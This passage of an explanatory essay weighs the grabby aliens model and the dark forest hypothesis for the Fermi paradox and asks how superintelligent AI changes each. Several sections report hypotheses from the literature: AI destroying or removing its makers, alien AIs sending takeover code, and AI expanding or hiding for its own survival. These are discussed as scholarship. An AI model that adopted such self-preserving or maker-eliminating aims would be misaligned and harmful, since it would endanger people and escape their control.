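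The estimate of the power *n* comes from Earth's history. When a planet completes its hard steps in time, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, even if some are much harder than others, and the time left over is about as long as one interval. Earth will have been habitable for about 5.4 billion years in total. Using the 1.1 billion years that remain for complex life as the interval gives about four hard steps, while using the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear gives about twelve. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle estimate and treat three to twelve as plausible.

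Hanson and colleagues estimate the timescale *k* from today's date by assuming that we are typical of civilizations that might become grabby, whether or not we do become grabby. They compare this to estimating a strange planet's gravity from how high you could jump, which works even if you stay on the ground.

The speed *s* is estimated from the fact that we see no grabby civilizations. If they expanded slowly, we would usually see them as enormous patches in the sky by now, and speeds below about a third of the speed of light are hard to reconcile with seeing none. Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light.

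With these estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the paper's galaxy density, that puts neighbouring civilizations roughly 400 million to 2.5 billion light-years apart. If our descendants expand, they would meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

### Why a fast expansion is hard to see coming

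If an expanding front starts at a distance *d* and moves at a speed *v*, its first light reaches us after *d*/*c* and the front itself after *d*/*v*. The warning time is the difference:

$$\frac{d}{v} - \frac{d}{c}$$

The expanding civilization fills a sphere inside the larger sphere that its light has reached. The share of the larger sphere that it already occupies is (*v*/*c*)<sup>3</sup>. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, this gives:

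| Speed of the front | Warning from a billion light-years away | Share of the lit region already occupied |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5*c* | 1 billion years | 12.5% |
| 0.9*c* | 111 million years | 73% |
| 0.99*c* | 10 million years | 97% |

A civilization expanding at 0.99*c* already occupies almost every place from which anyone could have seen it. New observers can arise only in the thin shell that its light has reached but it has not or, far more often, in places its light has not reached yet. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called his account of the model *Once we can see them, it's too late*. That is fair for the fastest expansion, but at half the speed of light the warning would last longer than animals have existed on Earth.

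### What the model implies about quiet civilizations

Grabby civilizations presumably begin as quiet ones. Let *R* be the number of quiet civilizations for each one that becomes grabby. If *R* is small, quiet civilizations must be rare, because otherwise grabby ones would be everywhere. Hanson and colleagues calculate that, with six hard steps, we should expect even one other civilization ever to have existed in our galaxy only if *R* exceeds 10,000. If quiet civilizations last a million years, we should expect one to be active now only if *R* exceeds ten million. These figures assume expansion at nearly the speed of light. At half that speed, they are four to eight times lower.

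The required ratio, *R*, grows in proportion to the number of civilizations. A dark forest of 10,000 civilizations in our galaxy today would need an *R* of over 100 billion. A believer in the dark forest can accept this and say that so few civilizations expand because they are afraid. Fear would then have to deter almost every civilization, even those strong enough to take whole galaxies.

Under the dark forest hypothesis, then, many civilizations are nearby and fear keeps them quiet. The grabby model explains the silence without fear. There is probably no one nearby, and the loud civilizations are so far away and expand so fast that their light has not reached us yet. Grabby civilizations might be hostile, but hiding from them would achieve little, since they take every region they reach whether or not anyone there has sent a signal. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's *What do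 you think of the Dark Forest theory?* similarly argues that malicious grabby aliens would not wait for a message before striking.

Continued silence fits both the dark forest hypothesis and the grabby model, so it cannot help us choose between them. We would have strong evidence against the dark forest hypothesis if we found a civilization that had been broadcasting, or visibly rebuilding its planetary system, for thousands of years without being attacked. Finding several quiet civilizations in our own galaxy would count against the grabby model, because *R*, the ratio of quiet to grabby civilizations, would have to be enormous. Evidence that planets of small stars cannot support advanced life would also weaken the grabby model, by making our early arrival less surprising.

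### Objections to the grabby model

The main published objection is that there may be no hard steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, argue that changes in the Earth's environment may have determined when intelligent life evolved. Humans need more than half of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much only for the last 9 percent of the Earth's history. A step that seems to have happened only once may also not be improbable. Other lineages could have taken it and died out, or the first to take it could have kept others from doing so. Mills and colleagues offer a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and do not claim to have disproved it.

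The 2021 paper already covers part of this objection. Fixed delays, such as waiting for oxygen, shorten the available time but leave the power law intact if some hard steps remain. If none remain, our early arrival is no longer a puzzle, and the main evidence for grabby civilizations is lost. Civilizations like ours would then probably be more common, which would make the silence harder to explain. The objection does not affect Kipping's calculation, which does not use hard steps.

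Kipping has also complained that the model assumes the same number of hard steps on every planet. In *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, Hanson answers that the difficulty of steps varies so widely that one number is probably far more likely than the rest. He also rejects Kipping's claim that Hanson gives humanity a one in 10,000 chance of becoming grabby. The paper on the model works out what follows from many different chances and does not pick one.

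The assumption that we would notice a grabby civilization is also weak. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could expand with a much fainter signature, which would make the lack of a visible frontier weaker evidence that none exists. Hanson and colleagues accept that this is possible. If so, we can no longer infer from the empty sky how fast grabby civilizations expand, and astronomers could look for faint circular borders where their territory begins. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) notes a tension with the principle that the universe looks much the same everywhere on large scales, but adds that searches of distant galaxies could test the idea.

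Researchers also disagree about what we can infer from our own existence. Tristan Cook replicated the model and concluded that reasoning as if we were a random pick from all actual observers does not imply that grabby civilizations lie in our future. Hanson praised the analysis and responded in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*. Hanson and colleagues note that a rival rule, which gives more weight to theories with more observers, favours larger values of *R*, which would leave more room for a dark forest. As Kipping says, nobody has a definitive theory of this kind of reasoning.

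### Whether there is a silence to explain

Both accounts assume that the silence is surprising. According to Mills and colleagues, most people who search for alien signals are not surprised by it, because they have searched very little of the sky.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord give a different reason in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. People usually put a single best guess for each factor into the Drake equation, which hides how uncertain the guesses are. In their toy example, nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilization at each star, and each could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for each gives 100 civilizations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and practically no chance of an empty one. Drawing each factor at random from its range gives an empty galaxy 21 percent of the time, because a few low values can make the product tiny.

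The real uncertainty is far greater, mainly because nobody knows how easily life begins. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used their own estimates of this uncertainty to put the chance that we are alone at 52 percent for the galaxy and 38 percent for the observable universe, before considering the silence. Recombining other researchers' published guesses gives 30 and 10 percent. Taking the silence into account raises their own figures to between 53 and 99.6 percent for the galaxy and between 39 and 85 percent for the observable universe. The low ends are based only on the failure to find signals from nearby stars. The high ends are based on the absence of any settlement, so they hold only if civilizations would spread and we would notice, contrary to the dark forest hypothesis.

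Suppose we would certainly have seen other civilizations in the galaxy unless all of them hid, and there is a 10 percent chance that they all would. If the probability that we are alone was 52 percent before considering the silence, the silence raises it to 92 percent and leaves 8 percent for a galaxy of hidden civilizations. With the same starting point, even someone certain that all civilizations would hide should think it slightly more likely that we are alone. If we start instead from the 30 percent that comes from published guesses, hiding is the more likely explanation only if the chance of universal hiding is above 43 percent.

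## What superintelligent AI changes

Universal hiding is a doubtful explanation for the silence, but AI might provide a different one, or make the fear behind the dark forest more plausible. Writers on the subject have claimed that civilizations build AI and die of it, that advanced aliens would themselves be AIs and therefore dangerous, and that AIs would turn the cosmos into a dark forest by expanding through it. The first claim conflicts with the other two if AI usually destroys itself along with its makers, because few attackers would then be left to fear.

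### AI as the Great Filter

The Great Filter is whatever makes it very unlikely that dead matter ends up as a civilization spreading visibly across space. The economist Robin Hanson, who introduced the idea, lists nine steps in *The Great Filter* (1998), from a suitable star system through cells, sex and tool-using animals to humanity's present stage and then a "colonization explosion". Nothing we can see has taken the last step, so at least one step must be much harder than it looks. The hard part may be behind us, which would make us rare, or ahead of us, which would make our prospects poor. Hanson therefore thinks that finding life elsewhere would be bad news, since it would suggest that the early steps are easy and that something stops civilizations later.

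Naudé describes a formula by Verendel and Häggström in which the expected number of colonizing civilizations is *Npq*. *N* is the number of planets where life could start, *p* is the chance that such a planet produces a civilization like ours, and *q* is the chance that this civilization goes on to colonize its galaxy. Suppose *N* is 7 × 10<sup>20</sup>, a figure Naudé uses, and *p* is one in a billion. We would then expect 700 billion civilizations to reach our stage. For the expected number of colonizers to be below one, *q* would have to be below one in 700 billion, and if AI is the filter, AI has to make it that small.

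The astronomer Michael Garrett thinks AI might destroy civilizations before they settle other planets. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) describes two ways this could happen. Rival groups could give AI control of weapons, and its fast decisions could turn a conflict into a nuclear war that destroys both the civilization and the AI. Later, a superintelligent AI would no longer need its makers and might remove them, for example by releasing a deadly virus. A species living on several planets could lose one and learn from the disaster. But Garrett expects every civilization to develop AI before it can spread to other planets, because AI research depends mostly on computation, while space travel is limited by energy, materials and a harsh environment.

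He concludes that civilizations last for only about 100 to 200 years after they begin using radio. In the Drake equation he sets the astronomical factors to 0.1 and the chances of life, intelligence and technology together to another 0.1, which gives

$$E \approx 0.01\,L$$

If civilizations have a lifetime *L* of 100 to 200 years, only one or two exist in the galaxy at a time, and our searches would probably miss them.

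The lifetime is inferred from the assumption that AI destroys civilizations before they settle a second planet, not measured. It is also an average, so a few long-lived survivors would raise it greatly. If one civilization in a thousand escaped and lasted a billion years, the average would be about a million years and the galaxy would hold 10,000 civilizations. To explain the silence, AI would have to destroy civilizations almost without exception, just as the dark forest answer requires fear to keep almost all of them quiet.

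A worse problem is that the AI may outlive its makers. Gregory Lewis argues in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* that AI wiping out civilizations like ours cannot be the main part of the filter, because we see no such AIs and none has wiped us out. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* adds that AI makes the paradox more acute, since machines could colonize space more easily than living things and their absence also needs explaining. Garrett grants that a machine civilization would be especially well adapted to space travel. He takes the absence of galaxy-spanning civilizations as further evidence of a filter, but AI destroying its makers cannot explain why the machines haven't spread through the galaxy themselves.

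This objection doesn't show that AI is safe. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* treats the lack of visible machines as a reason not to worry about AIs that consume everything in reach. But if life is rare, we could be the first in our region to build such an AI. We would also see an empty neighbourhood even if AI development usually ended with one, because of the selection effect behind the grabby aliens model, in which we could only have evolved somewhere that expanding civilisations or their machines hadn't yet reached.

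In *When two existential risks are better than one*, Miller treats the Great Filter and hostile AI as dangers that cannot both lie ahead of us. If a filter lies ahead, something will stop us before anything from Earth expands into space, but a runaway AI would itself expand. He finds that convincing evidence for both dangers could be more reassuring than convincing evidence for one, because strong evidence for two incompatible dangers may be a sign that we are too ready to see disasters.

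Garrett's claim still holds if the AI dies too. This could happen in a nuclear war, or if the AI killed its makers while it still depended on their power stations and chip factories. It would have to happen before the AI could run industry in space by itself. Sergey Ivliev guesses in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that humanity will reach that stage in 50 to 200 years. The claim also holds if the AI lives on but stays quiet. Ivliev discusses Sergey Popov's argument that rational AIs would give up galactic expansion because it is a project of prestige and romance. In either case, exceptions would have to be extremely rare.

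Some warnings about alien AI make sense only if the AI still exists to notice us. For example, Al-Sibai's *Paper Claims AI May Be a Civilization-Destroying "Great Filter"* describes a paper that blames AI for the silence and also says that revealing ourselves to an alien AI "may not be in our best interest".

### Whether advanced aliens would be AIs

Naudé assumes that Earth is not special, so AI should develop elsewhere much as he expects it to develop here. In his scenario, an AI learns to improve its own design and rapidly becomes superintelligent. Within about forty years it is the single highest authority on its planet, and after perhaps millions of years it can colonize the galaxy. Some civilizations may have begun hundreds of millions of years before ours, so any we meet would probably have gone through these stages long ago.

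Naudé then gives two reasons to fear such an AI. One is the dark forest argument, for which he uses the two small games in which the attacker loses nothing by striking. The other is that resources are finite, so civilizations have an incentive to take territory before their rivals do. He even suggests that the lack of evidence for alien AI may confirm the threat, although we would find the same lack of evidence if there were no alien AIs.

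Simulations give some support to the idea that aliens would be AIs. In *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, De Visscher (2020) drew the factors of the Drake equation at random 100,000 times. He assumed that only some biological civilizations would invent AI, but that AIs would last longer. AI dominated the galaxy in 48 percent of his main simulations and biological civilizations did in 16 percent. In the rest, the galaxy was empty.

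However, De Visscher counts AI as dominant whenever both kinds of civilization exist, because he assumes AI spreads faster. In another version, he gave both kinds the same range of lifespans. The median galaxy then had 68 biological civilizations and 0.68 AIs, yet AI still dominated in 48 percent of cases, against 29 percent for biology. This result depends heavily on the assumption that AI spreads faster. If AIs didn't spread, we would be more likely to meet biological civilizations.

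Being AIs would not make advanced aliens hostile. The payoffs in Naudé's games are the same whether the players are biological or artificial. He acknowledges a reply by Gale, Wandel and Hill, who argued in 2020 that superintelligent AIs may not see one another as threats or as resources to consume. They might prefer to cooperate or avoid each other. Humans tend to expect conflict because they evolved through it, and AIs have a different history. Naudé also quotes Lampton, who thinks advanced civilizations could explore by remote sensing and make whatever they need at home.

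These replies weaken the case that an AI would attack out of greed or ingrained hostility more than the case that it would attack out of fear. Liu's first axiom requires only that a civilization put survival first, and an AI with almost any long-term goal has a reason to avoid being destroyed. It could decide to strike without hating anyone. A better reason to doubt that it would strike is that an AI can keep copies of itself around several stars. If no single attack could destroy it, a suspicious neighbour would be less of a threat.

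### Hostile code in a signal

An alien AI might be able to attack us just by sending a message. Citing a 2022 essay by Matthew Barnett, Naudé suggests that such an AI could broadcast a program that takes over any civilization that runs it, or instructions for a bomb disguised as something useful. Turchin, in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, calls this a "SETI-attack". For one to happen, he says, other civilizations must exist and AI must be possible, among other conditions.

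The attack would also need our help. Aliens who have never seen our computers could hardly write a program that takes them over directly, so they would have to teach us how to run it and give us a reason to, perhaps by promising an end to disease. If astronomers published the whole message, the attack might need only one careless group to run the program.

Hostile signals would be most useful to AIs that expand slowly. An AI spreading at nearly the speed of light follows so closely behind its own signals that it could contact few victims before its ships arrived. A slower one could reach many more by signal. But such an AI would want as many civilizations as possible to hear it, and so far we have found no such beacon. Broadcasting would also reveal the AI to everyone else, so the strategy suits one that no longer fears other hunters. Radio silence would not protect us from it, because the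 danger comes from receiving its signals.

*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* raises the concern that the first such signals might come from Earth. It proposes that humans use their transmitters now to warn other civilizations that we may soon build an AI that would attack them this way. If the dark forest hypothesis is true, this would be a very bad message to send, because it would tell hunters where we are and that we are about to become dangerous.

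### Colonizing in self-defence

Miller and Felton (2017), in *The Fermi paradox, Bayes' rule, and existential risk management*, argue that a peaceful species has a reason to expand even if it doesn't want to. In a passage that Naudé quotes, they point out that evolution could easily produce a conquering or murderous species elsewhere. A civilization that leaves its neighbourhood empty may lose the resources there to such a species and eventually be overcome. Colonizing the neighbourhood might therefore be "a prudent means of self-defense".

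AI strengthens this argument because machines can colonize without carrying air, food or families. Hanson wrote in 1998 about self-reproducing machine intelligences weighing less than a kilogram. He expects some members of a civilization to expand even when most "fear contact with aliens", as long as nobody can stop them.

A cosmos full of such AIs could be very dangerous, but it would not be silent. Colonists would enclose stars to collect their light, take asteroids apart and meet other colonists at visible borders. Hanson similarly argues that probes sent to destroy other life have good reason to settle the systems they visit if doing so takes few resources, because settling produces more probes and leaves less for competitors.

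A civilization can stay safe either by hiding its location or by settling thousands of systems, too many for anyone to destroy. It is in most danger while expanding, when neighbours can see it but could still wipe it out. Naudé cites a 2011 warning by Baum and co-authors that humanity should avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilization, since others might strike before humanity grew into a threat. An AI that feared attack might therefore hide until it was ready, then expand as fast as it could. After that it would have little reason to hide, and the result would look more like the grabby aliens model than a dark forest.

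### AI that spreads unseen

Ivliev disputes the assumption that expansion has to be visible. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, he imagines AIs sending out small probes to observe other worlds and preserve archives and biological material. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light has about 4.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> joules of kinetic energy, roughly what a square kilometre of solar collectors near the Earth's orbit receives in nine hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years would be enough to send a probe to every star within 100 light-years. If each successful probe built two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years.

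He states the case for sending them as an inequality:

$$pV > c$$

Here *p* is the probability per billion years of a catastrophe that would destroy a civilization confined to one place, *V* is the value the civilization puts on its survival and its knowledge, and *c* is the value of the resources the probes require. Ivliev answers Popov that because *c* is tiny, almost any civilization that cares about its future should send some probes. Even an AI with no interest in an empire could want backups elsewhere in case of such a catastrophe.

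The inequality leaves out the possibility that a probe leads a hunter back to its makers. If sending probes raises the probability of a fatal attack by *r*, the condition becomes

$$(p - r)V > c$$

and low cost no longer settles the matter. When *r* is larger than *p*, the civilization should stay at home even if the probes are free. Ivliev's conclusion therefore depends on there being few hunters, or on the backups being so far away that they would survive an attack on their makers.

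Ivliev's AIs are quiet because small probes and low power use are efficient, and because uncontrolled replication would be risky for the AI itself. They need not fear anyone, or even suspect that anyone else exists. An AI that was only trying to be efficient would have had no reason to hide its machines, which makes this idea easier to test than the dark forest hypothesis. Ivliev recommends searching the Moon, the asteroids and stable orbits for small inactive machines.

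He concludes that no old civilization close enough to reach us ever developed its own industry in space, and he treats this, rather than quiet expansion, as the main explanation for the silence. Even at 1 percent of the speed of light, probes could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years, so we should expect to find some here if such a civilization had existed. This explanation does not require every civilization to cooperate in keeping secrets. But he says that searches for alien artifacts remain underdeveloped, so the lack of finds is weak evidence.

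Hanson's argument about competition gives another reason to doubt that every AI would remain quiet. Groups that use more of the available resources tend to outgrow those that use less, and even beings who only want to live in virtual worlds would want more matter and energy for their computers. A single AI that chose to grow rather than conserve resources could make a whole region visible.

### Whether fear of older civilizations would restrain our AI

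A superintelligent AI built on Earth would be a newcomer, and if it thought that older and stronger civilizations might be watching, it could have a selfish reason to behave well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops a broader version of this idea in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024). He argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more powerful entities whose preferences or agreements prevail at the largest scale. These could be galactic civilizations, other superintelligences, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. Such a host may have norms, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligent AI would be better than we are at working out what they are and why it might be prudent to follow them.

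In the dark forest, it is sensible to hide from unknown powers or shoot them. The AI Bostrom proposes would try to be a good citizen, cooperating with them and limiting what it takes. He thinks its willingness to do this may depend on how easily its goals can be satisfied. Humans would much rather have a guaranteed galaxy than a 1 percent chance of a hundred galaxies. An AI that always wanted more would find the gamble more attractive, and so might be harder to deter.

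The host may even want us to build superintelligent AI, because a cooperative one could become a useful trading partner. Liu's hunters would see its creation as a reason to attack. Yet Bostrom's argument does not depend on neighbours who could attack. He thinks it is far from certain that the observable universe contains other civilizations, "and arguably not even likely". Most of his reasons for believing in a host come from possible simulations, an infinite universe or other universes. A distant host might influence an AI only because each predicts the other's actions and takes them into account.

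It is unclear whether any of this would protect humans. Fear of being seen might stop an AI from rebuilding the Solar System, but the AI could kill everyone on Earth without doing anything visible from another star. For humans to be safe, the AI would have to believe that the host cares how an AI treats its makers. Bostrom allows that the host might care about the welfare of beings outside its control, but nobody knows the host's norms.

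### A strike that takes 300 years

Suppose a hunter lives 100 light-years from a young civilization and attacks as soon as it detects radio. The first signal takes 100 years to arrive. A weapon travelling at half the speed of light takes another 200 years to reach the target, so it lands 300 years after the signal left. Humans began using radio in the 1890s, so on this schedule the weapon would reach Earth in the 2190s.

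For a distance *d* and a weapon speed *v*, the delay is

$$\frac{d}{c} + \frac{d}{v}$$

where *c* is again the speed of light. The table shows how quickly it grows.

| Distance to the target | Weapon near light speed | Weapon at 0.5*c* | Weapon at 0.1*c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 20 years | 30 years | 110 years |
| 50 light-years | 100 years | 150 years | 550 years |
| 100 light-years | 200 years | 300 years | 1,100 years |
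| 200 light-years | 400 years | 600 years | 2,200 years |

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures progress by how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its test tasks, which mostly involve software. Nobody knows how long such a trend can last, but a civilization could change beyond recognition in much less than 300 years.

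This makes an early strike more urgent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hunter expects superintelligent AI to appear between 150 and 400 years after the first radio, with every year equally likely. If the hunter fires at once, its weapon has a 40 percent chance of arriving before the AI. If it first spends 50 years confirming that the signal is real, the chance falls to 20 percent.

It also makes the strike less reliable. Even the immediate attack is more likely than not to arrive after the AI exists, and the AI might detect the weapon, deflect it or already have copies around other stars. It might also work out who fired. To be confident of winning, a hunter must be very close or already have weapons near the target, as a network of berserkers would.

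### Whether to speed up AI

Naudé concludes that humanity should develop AI faster, because he thinks only a superintelligent AI might be able to detect alien ones and protect us from them. He argues in a footnote that an alien AI may eventually wipe us out if we don't have our own, and that having one gives us "at least a small probability of survival". He also recommends economic growth, more research on the Fermi paradox and perhaps radio silence in the meantime.

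Garrett starts from the same silence and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He wants settlements beyond the Earth and strict international regulation of AI, although he fears that effective regulation may be impossible. Naudé compares building superintelligent AI with never building it, which leaves open the option of building it later and more carefully. Bostrom distinguishes between delaying and never building when he considers what a cosmic host would want. The host might object to delays that make it much more likely that we never build superintelligent AI, such as a worldwide ban that becomes harder to lift over time. It would be less concerned about a leading developer pausing for six months to check its safety measures, since competitors will eventually catch up.

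Building AI sooner also has very little benefit if the danger is an expanding alien civilization. Naudé cites an estimate that we might meet one in about 500 million years. If the meeting were equally likely in any century of that period, building AI a century sooner would avoid a risk of about one in five million. If hurrying raised the chance that our own AI destroyed us by one percentage point, that added risk would be 50,000 times as large.

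Nearby hunters would strengthen the case for developing AI quickly, because a weapon could already be on its way. But if they had fired as soon as they detected our television signals from the early 1950s, and their weapons travelled at half the speed of light, any weapon launched from within about 25 light-years would have reached us by now. A hunter 100 light-years away would not receive those signals until the early 2050s, and its weapon would arrive around 2250. That would give humanity more than two centuries to build a defence, so it would not need to accept a more dangerous AI to get that defence a few years sooner.
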